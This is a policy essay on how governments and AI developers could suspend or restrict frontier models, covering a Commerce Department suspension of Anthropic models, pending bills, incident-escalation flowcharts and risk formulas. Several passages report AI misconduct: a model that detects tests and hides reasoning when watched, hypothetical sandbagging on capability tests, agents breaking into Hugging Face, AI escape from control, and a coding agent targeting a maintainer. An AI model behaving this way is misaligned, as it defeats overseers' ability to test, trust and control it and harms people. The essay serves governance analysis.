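Sacks said the technique in the report enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

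Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and ran these tests itself. But it named the models, most of which anyone can use, so a rival or an official with the Amazon report could check the claim. The government published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The choice of target also raises doubt about the government's motive. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. Outsiders could not tell whether the security concern was a pretext, because Commerce had not said beforehand what sort of jailbreak would justify a suspension.

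Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The company thinks people will eventually find ways around any model's safeguards, so a rule that suspends a model for any jailbreak at all would suspend every model.

#### What changed before access returned

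On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes the letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" after weeks of negotiations. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's one technical change in between was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It also says that far weaker models would do what the classifier blocks.

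The other changes were promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick, the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" sits oddly with an order issued four weeks earlier that disclaimed licensing.

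#### Nobody was following a ladder

None of this was a pre-agreed step, and Just Security called the episode an improvisation. The June executive order set up voluntary access before release and did not cover recalling a model already on sale. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company kept Fable 5 available until the letter arrived. Commerce used an existing legal tool for a new purpose, without a published trigger. The two sides worked out the rule for lifting the restrictions while the models were offline.

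A single improvised letter removed two models from the market in an evening, which no company's framework has been shown to do against the company's wishes. But the order was poorly suited to the problem. Americans lost access to Fable 5 even though the letter did not cover them, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. Allied governments that were already using Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in their own critical systems lost them too. Rozenshtein observed that a control on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The order also applied only to foreigners' access, so it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the model internally or training a stronger one.

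The suspension also changed how companies respond to requests, because a voluntary framework is harder to treat as optional after watching the government switch off a competitor's product. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A technique that only reproduces what weaker models offer would score low on the first criterion. If Commerce and Anthropic had agreed on such a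 scale in May, they would still have argued about the score, but a third party could have checked it.

### Proposals for a power to stop models

Existing American law probably would not let the government halt the training of a model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has claimed that the government could already require companies to slow down. A commenter on its post replied that no statute mentions training runs or limits on capability, and that officials would have to stretch the Defense Production Act, which is meant to increase factory production, or an emergency-powers law that the Supreme Court had recently read narrowly. A blog comment is weak authority, but the legal trouble over the June letter, which attempted much less, supports the commenter's view.

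The FRONTIER Act would create an explicit power. Its leading sponsors in the House are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in early September. The bill would put developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed independent verification organisations would continually assess the largest developers.

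Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines catastrophe as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill as a visibility bill "at heart", backed by a strong enforcement power.

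Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a rival bill on the same day in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, which they would need to carry out an order to stop.

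Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which became public in October 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and notify Commerce within 72 hours of finding such a threat. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to order a suspension. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

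Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures for deaths and damage, so the main difference is who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce makes the finding and issues the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the secretary has to convince a judge. After June it's easy to see why Anthropic prefers a judge, and there is a good argument for it, since a judge would have asked Commerce for the details missing from its letter. But going to court takes time, and an AI system loose on the internet could do a lot of damage in the 72 hours an evaluator has to report, before Commerce has even gone to court.

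Anthropic's bill also sets a high threshold, an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has publicly shown that the Amazon report implied such a risk, so on the public evidence the bill would not have allowed the June suspension. Readers who think the suspension was a mistake will count this in the bill's favour, but a company subject to the law wrote it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that these were "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June.

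Anthropic made a related proposal to California. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed order N-9-26, which asks state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems by 16 November. The order creates no new duties for developers. A Russian news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's submissions. Anthropic proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI instead proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises.

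OpenAI's version is quicker because the developer acts without waiting for a court. It leaves the decision with the developer, although the state could punish a developer for hesitating if the law required it to act. Anthropic's version covers cases where a company refuses to act.

Anthropic's two proposals are not fully consistent. In California it wanted a state-run fund to pay evaluators, so that developers would not pay their own evaluators, but its federal draft lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The federal draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the draft's ban on suspensions by other officers extended to state officials, it would cancel the power Anthropic had proposed giving California's attorney general.

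| Power | Who orders the stop | Condition | What the order can restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Availability on the EU market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security; no published standard for models | Access by foreign nationals | Used in June 2026; legal reach disputed |
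| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary determination | Development, deployment, internal use | In committee in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The system could cause catastrophic harm | Operation of the model | Announced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's federal draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat from one of three named causes | Release and use | Draft, October 2026 |
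| Anthropic's California proposal | Court, at the attorney general's request | Independent review confirms a catastrophic risk | Deployment, internal use, further development | Submitted October 2026 |

Most of these are single steps at the top of a ladder. The American proposals combine reports at the bottom with an emergency order at the top, and mostly leave the steps in between to the companies' own frameworks. A model that has become worrying but doesn't yet threaten 50 lives would remain its developer's responsibility.

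### China's four phases

Since 2023, China has required providers of public-facing AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues describe this assessment as mostly about content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. A model could therefore pass even if it were very good at helping someone design a pathogen.

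China addresses catastrophic AI risk through its national emergency system. Under the Emergency Response Law, officials handle any emergency in four phases. They work to prevent and prepare for emergencies, monitor for early signs of one, contain it and rescue people, and then rebuild and learn from it. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

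The severity levels are closer to the steps of a restriction ladder than the phases are, because the phases follow one another in time. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers' frameworks could cover much of the first two phases. In the prevention phase, a developer would write down its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. In the monitoring phase, it would test its models at set intervals, and the authorities would learn from the results when a threshold was near. The third phase includes suspending a dangerous model, and the fourth includes learning from the episode.

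In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework under which developers strengthen protections at "yellow lines" and may limit development or release at "red lines". Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to write their own frameworks, but none had published one, according to Zhang and colleagues. The paper therefore recommends that regulators make frameworks compulsory, and cites Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 as a reason not to rely on voluntary ones.

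The argument is strongest for prevention. It is weaker for early warning, which depends on developers reporting bad news about their own models to a government that can punish them. Even if the law required developers to have a framework, they would still be tempted to test their models leniently. The frameworks' gaps would also remain, including the shortage of steps that respond to what a model has actually done.

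Chinese regulators have shown that they can restrict an AI system quickly. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators limited its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. Zhang and colleagues say that the response resembled parts of the emergency framework. They do not show that the framework required it, so the episode is better evidence that the state can restrict AI use in its own agencies and companies than that the framework worked.

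### Rules written before the emergency

A national order can't stop a model that runs in another country. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding international agreement close to impossible at present, because the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation. In their paper for the think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they expect that a crisis could briefly change this, and they argue that governments should have agreements ready to sign when it does.

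The paper's example is a treaty amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft existed years before governments were willing to agree on it, so they could move fairly quickly when they met in Kigali in 2016. For AI, the paper recommends drafts with a fixed core of obligations and definitions, and separate modules that governments can match to the crisis. It says existing bodies should enforce the agreements where possible. Red lines agreed in advance would activate particular protocols, and each country would settle its own emergency decision-making powers, including trigger conditions and democratic accountability.

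The Kigali example does show that a ready draft saves time once governments want an agreement. But those negotiators were amending a treaty that already had members, procedures and a long record, and AI has no equivalent. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest leaving difficult questions of enforcement and sovereignty until governments approve the agreement and bring it into force, which may be sensible diplomacy but puts off the part most likely to fail. They concede that whether governments use any draft will depend on political will at the time, and cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a worldwide crisis that produced little lasting cooperation.

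The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants the rules written early, but it worries more that governments will act too broadly and not stop than that they will be unable to act. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. Once a governor declares an emergency, these laws may allow him or her to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. During the pandemic, several states limited such powers only after governors had used them.

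Cato proposes that a governor should need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved, before declaring an AI emergency. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning that nobody outside had examined would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need new evidence and another vote. The law would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

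Cato wrote these rules for governors, but they are also a useful test of the federal government's actions in June. Neither side has described an independent technical finding that came before the letter. The controls had no published end date and lasted 18 days, so under a 14-day limit they would have lapsed on 26 June unless Congress had voted to keep them. They were too broad, because they led Anthropic to cut off everyone, and poorly matched to the danger, because they did not restrict internal use by Americans.

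Cato says none of its reforms would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis. That is hard to reconcile with its demand for independent findings first, because a technical body may need days to work out what an AI system has done. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is one solution, since it lets the official act on a preliminary determination. If such an order lapsed after a few days unless an independent body confirmed the danger, the government could act as fast as it did in June but would still have to produce its evidence.

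## What should trigger a step?

The Commerce Department had no published trigger when it suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026. The trigger for a step on a ladder can be what a model does in tests, what it has done in the world, or how much computing power its developer used. It can also be the developer's failure to make a convincing safety case, which puts the burden on the developer.

| Trigger | How early it warns | Who can observe it | How someone can game it |
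|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Before release, often during training | The developer, and outsiders it gives access to | The developer tests half-heartedly, or the model hides its ability |
| Incident | After something has gone wrong, though a near miss may precede serious harm | Developers see the model misbehave; victims, police and intelligence agencies see the harm | The developer doesn't look, doesn't report, or treats one large problem as many small ones |
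| Computing power | Before training starts | The developer and whoever runs the data centre | The developer stays just under the limit, or gets more ability from the same computing power |
| Failure of a safety case | At each decision to train, use or release a model | The developer and whoever reviews the case | The developer finds a lenient reviewer or leaves out awkward evidence |

Computing power gives the longest notice, because a company has to secure its chips before it can train anything. Outsiders can also measure it without studying the model. The EU's AI Act already uses it, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. But a model that took a lot of computation to train may be harmless, and a company can stop just short of the limit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that bank regulators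 saw banks behave this way around fixed thresholds. Even if no company does this, the limit becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Once researchers can get the same ability from a third of the computation, models that last year's limit would have caught can fall below it.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they only work if the model shows what it can do. A developer that gives its testers little time and poor tools will get reassuring results. The model may also distort the results. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading it. This doesn't show that Astra hid an ability, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence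 if the model knows it is being tested.

Incidents are harder to explain away than test scores. A company can dispute what a score means, but it will struggle to deny that a model can hack computers once it has broken into a hospital's. The drawback is that a step triggered by an incident comes only after the harm has happened.

The main advantage of requiring a safety case is that a model is held back when nobody knows whether it is safe. According to Rodriguez, Astra's testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If release had required a safety case, that doubt would have been enough to stop it.

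Somebody still has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Amodei has proposed compulsory risk assessments, which are similar to safety cases. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported the idea but asked who would audit the reports and who would decide what they must contain. He couldn't see how to specify a report that would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game if it wanted to.

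### False alarms

Even a test run honestly makes mistakes, and testing more often produces more of them. Suppose a company tests its models for hacking ability twenty times a year. The test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 percent of the time and catches a dangerous one 90 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable for a test of this kind.

A company whose models are all harmless gets through one check without an alarm with probability 0.95, and through twenty with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is therefore

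$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The company can tolerate the alarm if it triggers weekly testing, but if it triggers a halt to training, the company will stop its core work for no reason in about two years out of three.

The company could act only when two different tests both raise an alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in the same check with probability $0.05^2=0.0025$, and the yearly chance of a false alarm from both falls to $1-0.9975^{20}$, or about 5 percent. But both tests now have to detect a dangerous model, which happens with probability $0.9^2=0.81$, so the company misses 19 dangerous models in 100 instead of 10. It could also act when either test raises an alarm.

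| Rule | At least one false alarm in twenty checks | Dangerous model caught in one check |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 64% | 90% |
| Two tests must agree | 5% | 81% |
| Either of two tests is enough | 87% | 99% |

A ladder can use the either-test rule for closer monitoring and the agreement rule for a halt.

How much managers should trust an alarm also depends on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 checks involve a dangerous model. A single test catches 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms on the rest, so nearly three in four alarms are false. Managers would usually be right to ignore these alarms, and could get into the habit of doing so. If two tests must agree, the company gets about 16 real alarms and only two or three false ones.

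All of these improvements depend on the two tests failing for separate reasons, and they probably don't. The same staff may have written both, with the same software, using hacking exercises that the model saw during training. A harmless model that had memorised the exercises would set off both alarms at once. If the false alarms have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both tests raise one in the same check is

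$$0.05^2+\rho\,(0.05)(0.95).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the chance of a false alarm is 2.6 percent per check and about 41 percent over the year. The company has paid for two tests but lost most of the protection against false alarms.

Misses are a bigger problem when both tests fail together. Suppose that in half of the checks, a dangerous model recognises both tests and deliberately does badly on them. The agreement rule then catches it in only about 40 percent of checks, and the either-test rule catches it in just under 50 percent, down from 99. Adding a third and fourth test of the same sort would not raise the catch rate above 50 percent. The company would do better to combine the test with evidence that fails for different reasons, such as logs of the model helping staff with real work.

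The twenty checks aren't independent either. A quirk that causes a wrong result in March will probably cause it again in April if nobody has changed the test or the model. The share of years with a false alarm is therefore lower than 64 percent, but false alarms come in runs, and repeating a test that missed a dangerous model is less likely to catch it than if the checks were independent.

### Deciding which incidents count

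An incident trigger needs a rule for telling serious incidents from trivial ones while the facts are still coming in. The most developed rule so far is in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026), which sets out when a country should bring in other countries to deal with an AI incident. The rule wasn't designed for a ladder covering one company's model, but whoever applies it must also decide quickly, on partial information, whether to move up a level.

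They began with 27 considerations taken from AI regulation, incident databases and the rules for emergencies such as disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. They kept eight and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If not, it goes no further.
2. Is this kind of incident in scope? Some countries may want to leave out military uses.
3. Does it meet one of a few conditions that call for escalation at once?
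4. Is it part of a pattern? If it is, assess the combined harm.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? Harm above the threshold calls for escalation.
6. If the harm is below the threshold, is the incident spreading across borders in a way that countries need to contain together?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with effects outside the country where it happened?
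8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The flowchart has three possible results: escalation, which mobilises other countries; an alert, which gives them information or support; and no international action. A near miss can lead to an alert.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado list three conditions that lead straight to escalation: expert-level help with making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. They explain that these cases leave little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm. By this standard, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would arguably have called for immediate escalation,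 without anyone having to estimate the damage first.

Gomez and colleagues split the question of irreversibility into four layers: whether the developer can stop the harmful process, whether it can regain control of the system, whether it can restore the model and data, and whether society can recover. Each layer gets a score $D$ from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (no recovery). An incident can score near 0 on the first layer and 1 on the second if the system has stopped doing harm but its developer can no longer direct it. If control is permanently lost, the later layers automatically score 1, because any repair would require control. When the consequences are still unclear and may be irreversible, the assessor provisionally treats the incident as severe.

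The researchers then applied the flowchart to ten reported incidents and to variations with changed details, such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalation |
| Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalation |
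| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million authentication tokens | Alert |
| OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalation |
| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
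| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed AI involvement | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalation |
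| A network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalation |

The flowchart discards the school shooting at the first question because the AI system could have helped detect the attack but did not help cause it. That may be a sensible rule for deciding whether to call in other governments, but it would be a poor one for a developer's own ladder. When a threat is flagged and nobody passes it on, the safeguards the ladder relies on have failed.

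The exercise was useful mainly for finding rules that miss cases. One such rule is to wait for confirmed harm, which Gomez and colleagues found to be a problem under both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be severe and irreversible. The conditions Gomez and colleagues propose for immediate escalation are meant to close this gap.

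Another rule is to assess each incident separately. One fake image may fall far below any threshold for an international response, but 6,700 an hour may not. The researchers suggest grouping small incidents that happen within a set period and share a cause, such as the same model, kind of behaviour or attacker.

Legal wording causes a third kind of miss. The AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. A lawyer might need months to decide whether one had occurred, and an engineer on call at night couldn't decide at all. The remedy is to agree beforehand on a measurable proxy for the legal category, and to rehearse with real cases to find terms that people can't apply.

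Rules triggered by events also miss harm that has no clear starting point. For example, half a million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of a mental health crisis, but no single failure caused this. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure such harms continuously and report any spike or sustained rise above the normal level. Nobody has yet agreed what the normal level is, so each developer in effect chooses its own.

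Better rules won't help if the people applying them don't know about the incident. For most types of incident, the early signs appear almost entirely inside AI companies, which the researchers describe as having the "least institutional incentive to report" them. The researchers therefore argue for compulsory reporting. But compulsory reporting by developers would have missed the Russian influence campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it, so an incident trigger needs a way for people like them to report what they find.

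Ten cases are enough to expose a bad rule, but they can't establish how often a good one would raise a false alarm, because the researchers picked them to test particular difficulties and made the judgement calls themselves. Measuring the false alarm rate would require running the flowchart on a few hundred ordinary incidents, preferably with several assessors who don't see each other's answers.

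### A formula borrowed from banking

Most triggers look at one model or one incident at a time. Bank regulators made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they checked each bank without noticing that many were exposed to the same danger. They have since added "macro-prudential" rules, which deal with risk building up across the whole system. The international Basel III standards also require banks to hold more capital, money that can absorb losses, against riskier assets.

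In July 2026, Mehta proposed something similar for the models that AI companies use internally. Companies, researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to expert groups with plans already prepared. Three measurements would determine how tightly a company had to restrict each model. A riskier model would need a larger "buffer", meaning more testing, more independent audits and tighter operating limits.

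The main measurement estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong aims. Mehta calls it Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR:

$$\text{ECAR}=C\times A\times R.$$

$C$ is the computing power used to train the model. $A$ is its autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system the industry has built. $R$ is its reach, measured in the same way against the most widely deployed model. A powerful model that nobody has connected to anything would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of $R$ for very capable models.

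The next measurement counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, but gives less weight to some hours than others:

$$\text{Cumulative red-team hours}=\sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i.$$

For each group of testers $i$, $h_i$ is the number of hours, $\iota_i$ is how independent the group is of the company, and $\alpha_i$ is how much access it has to the model. The last measurement, the Alignment Robustness Score, is a rating from 0 to 1 of how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and in unfamiliar situations.

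Mehta works through an example with an imaginary Model X, and every number in it is illustrative. About 400 researchers use the model inside one company, and it can write to the automated system that supplies code for the company's products. Its training took $3\times10^{26}$ operations. The estimate for autonomy is 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85, and for reach 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimates give

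$$3\times10^{26}\times0.70\times0.15=3.15\times10^{25},$$

which is below the $5\times10^{25}$ at which the strictest tier begins. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, and under Mehta's rule the regulator takes the top of each range:

$$3\times10^{26}\times0.85\times0.25\approx6.4\times10^{25}.$$

Model X falls in the strictest tier because of what the company did not disclose. A developer that wants a lower score therefore has a reason to disclose more, which is a good way to address the problem that developers hold most of the evidence.

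Most of the testers who have spent 1,680 hours on Model X work for the company, which weakens the testing record.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X scores 0.62, so the company must limit the model's network access, cut its link to the product code until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

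The weights would encourage companies to open their models to outsiders, because that would be the quickest way out of the restrictions. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the company's own team would have to work another 1,373 hours. A fully independent institute would need 412 hours with full access, or 1,030 with the limited access it has now.

Measuring autonomy and reach against the rest of the industry causes more trouble. Suppose a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. Model X's autonomy score halves, its cautious ECAR falls to about $3.2\times10^{25}$, and it drops out of the strictest tier although nothing about it has changed. Unless the regulator also lowered the tier boundaries, a general rise in autonomy would loosen the restrictions on every model except the newest. Mehta, however, sees the scale's movement with the industry as an advantage.

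Other parts of the proposal do respond to industry-wide change. One index tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the leading companies is growing, and the regulator would have to consider tightening everyone's buffers when the index surges. Another signal is triggered when the same type of jailbreak works at two or more companies within a reporting period, which no company could see alone. Because averages over past months react slowly, a model that crosses a preset capability threshold would face tighter controls immediately.

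Mehta expects companies to game all three measurements, as banks have gamed theirs. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own calculation of its risk can't fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. The AI version would have standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. Companies would publish both their own figure and the standard one so outsiders could see the gap.

The comparison with banks is still strained. Nobody can audit an AI model's ability the way an auditor checks a bank's balance sheet. AI also changes within weeks, and it has no equivalent of a central bank to rescue the system if the buffers fail. Mehta acknowledges these problems, along with the danger that the ratios and tiers will look more rigorous than they are. No American agency currently has authority to require the reports, so the plan is to begin with a voluntary pilot. Until someone runs that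 pilot, the tier boundaries are guesses, and the formula is mainly useful for making people write down their estimates.

### Capability thresholds or a cap on computing power?

By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they wanted AI to advance more slowly, and the debate shifted to how to slow it. Amodei wanted to hold back more capable models until their safeguards caught up. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the same position in their own essay. The AI Futures Project preferred to cap the computing power that companies use to develop new AI, however capable or well protected their models were.

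According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei had become more worried because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

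In the November essay, Amodei nevertheless opposed stopping AI development. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that companies could build it safely. A capability threshold fits these views because it restricts a model only while its safeguards lag behind its capabilities. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objected that Amodei hadn't explained how he would find this out, so the promise doesn't specify what observation would trigger a stop.

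Lifland (2026) set out the AI Futures Project's disagreement with Amodei's approach in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and referred readers to an earlier post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. His main objection was that nobody can yet assess the risk from an advanced model well enough to avoid contested judgement calls, so a threshold leaves the hardest decisions to argument. He still thought that governments should have the power to block dangerous models, because the alternative was to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

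AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also warned that rules based on assessed risk are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk is partly a matter of opinion. The June suspension makes that a serious objection. An official who dislikes a company can find its safety case unconvincing. It is harder to claim that the company has used twice as many chips as it has, at least if someone else can check the count.

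The same post contains the best argument for limits based on risk. They would give a company a reason to use a safer method, even one ten times less efficient, because it would lower the company's assessed risk. The company could also move ahead when it had a strong safety case, which would give researchers longer to work with capable models. A cap on computing power offers neither incentive, since careful and reckless companies get the same allowance, and if anything it penalizes the less efficient method. The AI Futures Project accepted that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, but doubted that governments would run it well.

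People can game a cap too. A company might describe research as customer service, or find algorithms that get more from each chip. The cap would need inspectors who could tell one use of a data centre from another. That is still easier than telling whether a model is secretly planning sabotage, and the group's case for a cap depends on that difference.

The argument about triggers rests on a disagreement about how much time is needed to reduce the risk. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, a threshold that holds back the worst models for a few months at a time could be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume development, slowly, only if China seemed determined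 to race. A trigger that takes effect only once a particular model looks dangerous would be of little use to someone who holds this view.

China is also the usual objection to a cap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If it took three times as much, a company that gave up two-thirds of its chips would fall only one step behind. This may also weaken the case for a cap, since even a severe one would delay progress by only one step.

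Delaying release, by contrast, would make Chinese companies wait longer for new American models to copy, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to hold or even widen. But American companies would keep building more capable models in the meantime. A threshold that restricts only release would therefore protect the public from misuse without slowing the automated research that worries both Amodei and Lifland.

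Part of the dispute comes from comparing a trigger, such as a capability threshold, with a measure it could trigger, such as a cap on computing power. A cap that applies from the start, whatever the models can do, is not a step on a ladder, and neither is Anthropic's waiting period. But a ladder can include a cap that takes effect when a threshold is crossed. IFP, a think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, policy would push it to move computing power and staff away from that research and towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

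This imposes a cap that outsiders can measure, but only on companies that have already done something dangerous. It also brings back the problem the AI Futures Project wanted to avoid, because somebody has to decide when automated research has become dangerous, and Anthropic has struggled to define that point.

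## What should each step restrict, and when should it be lifted?

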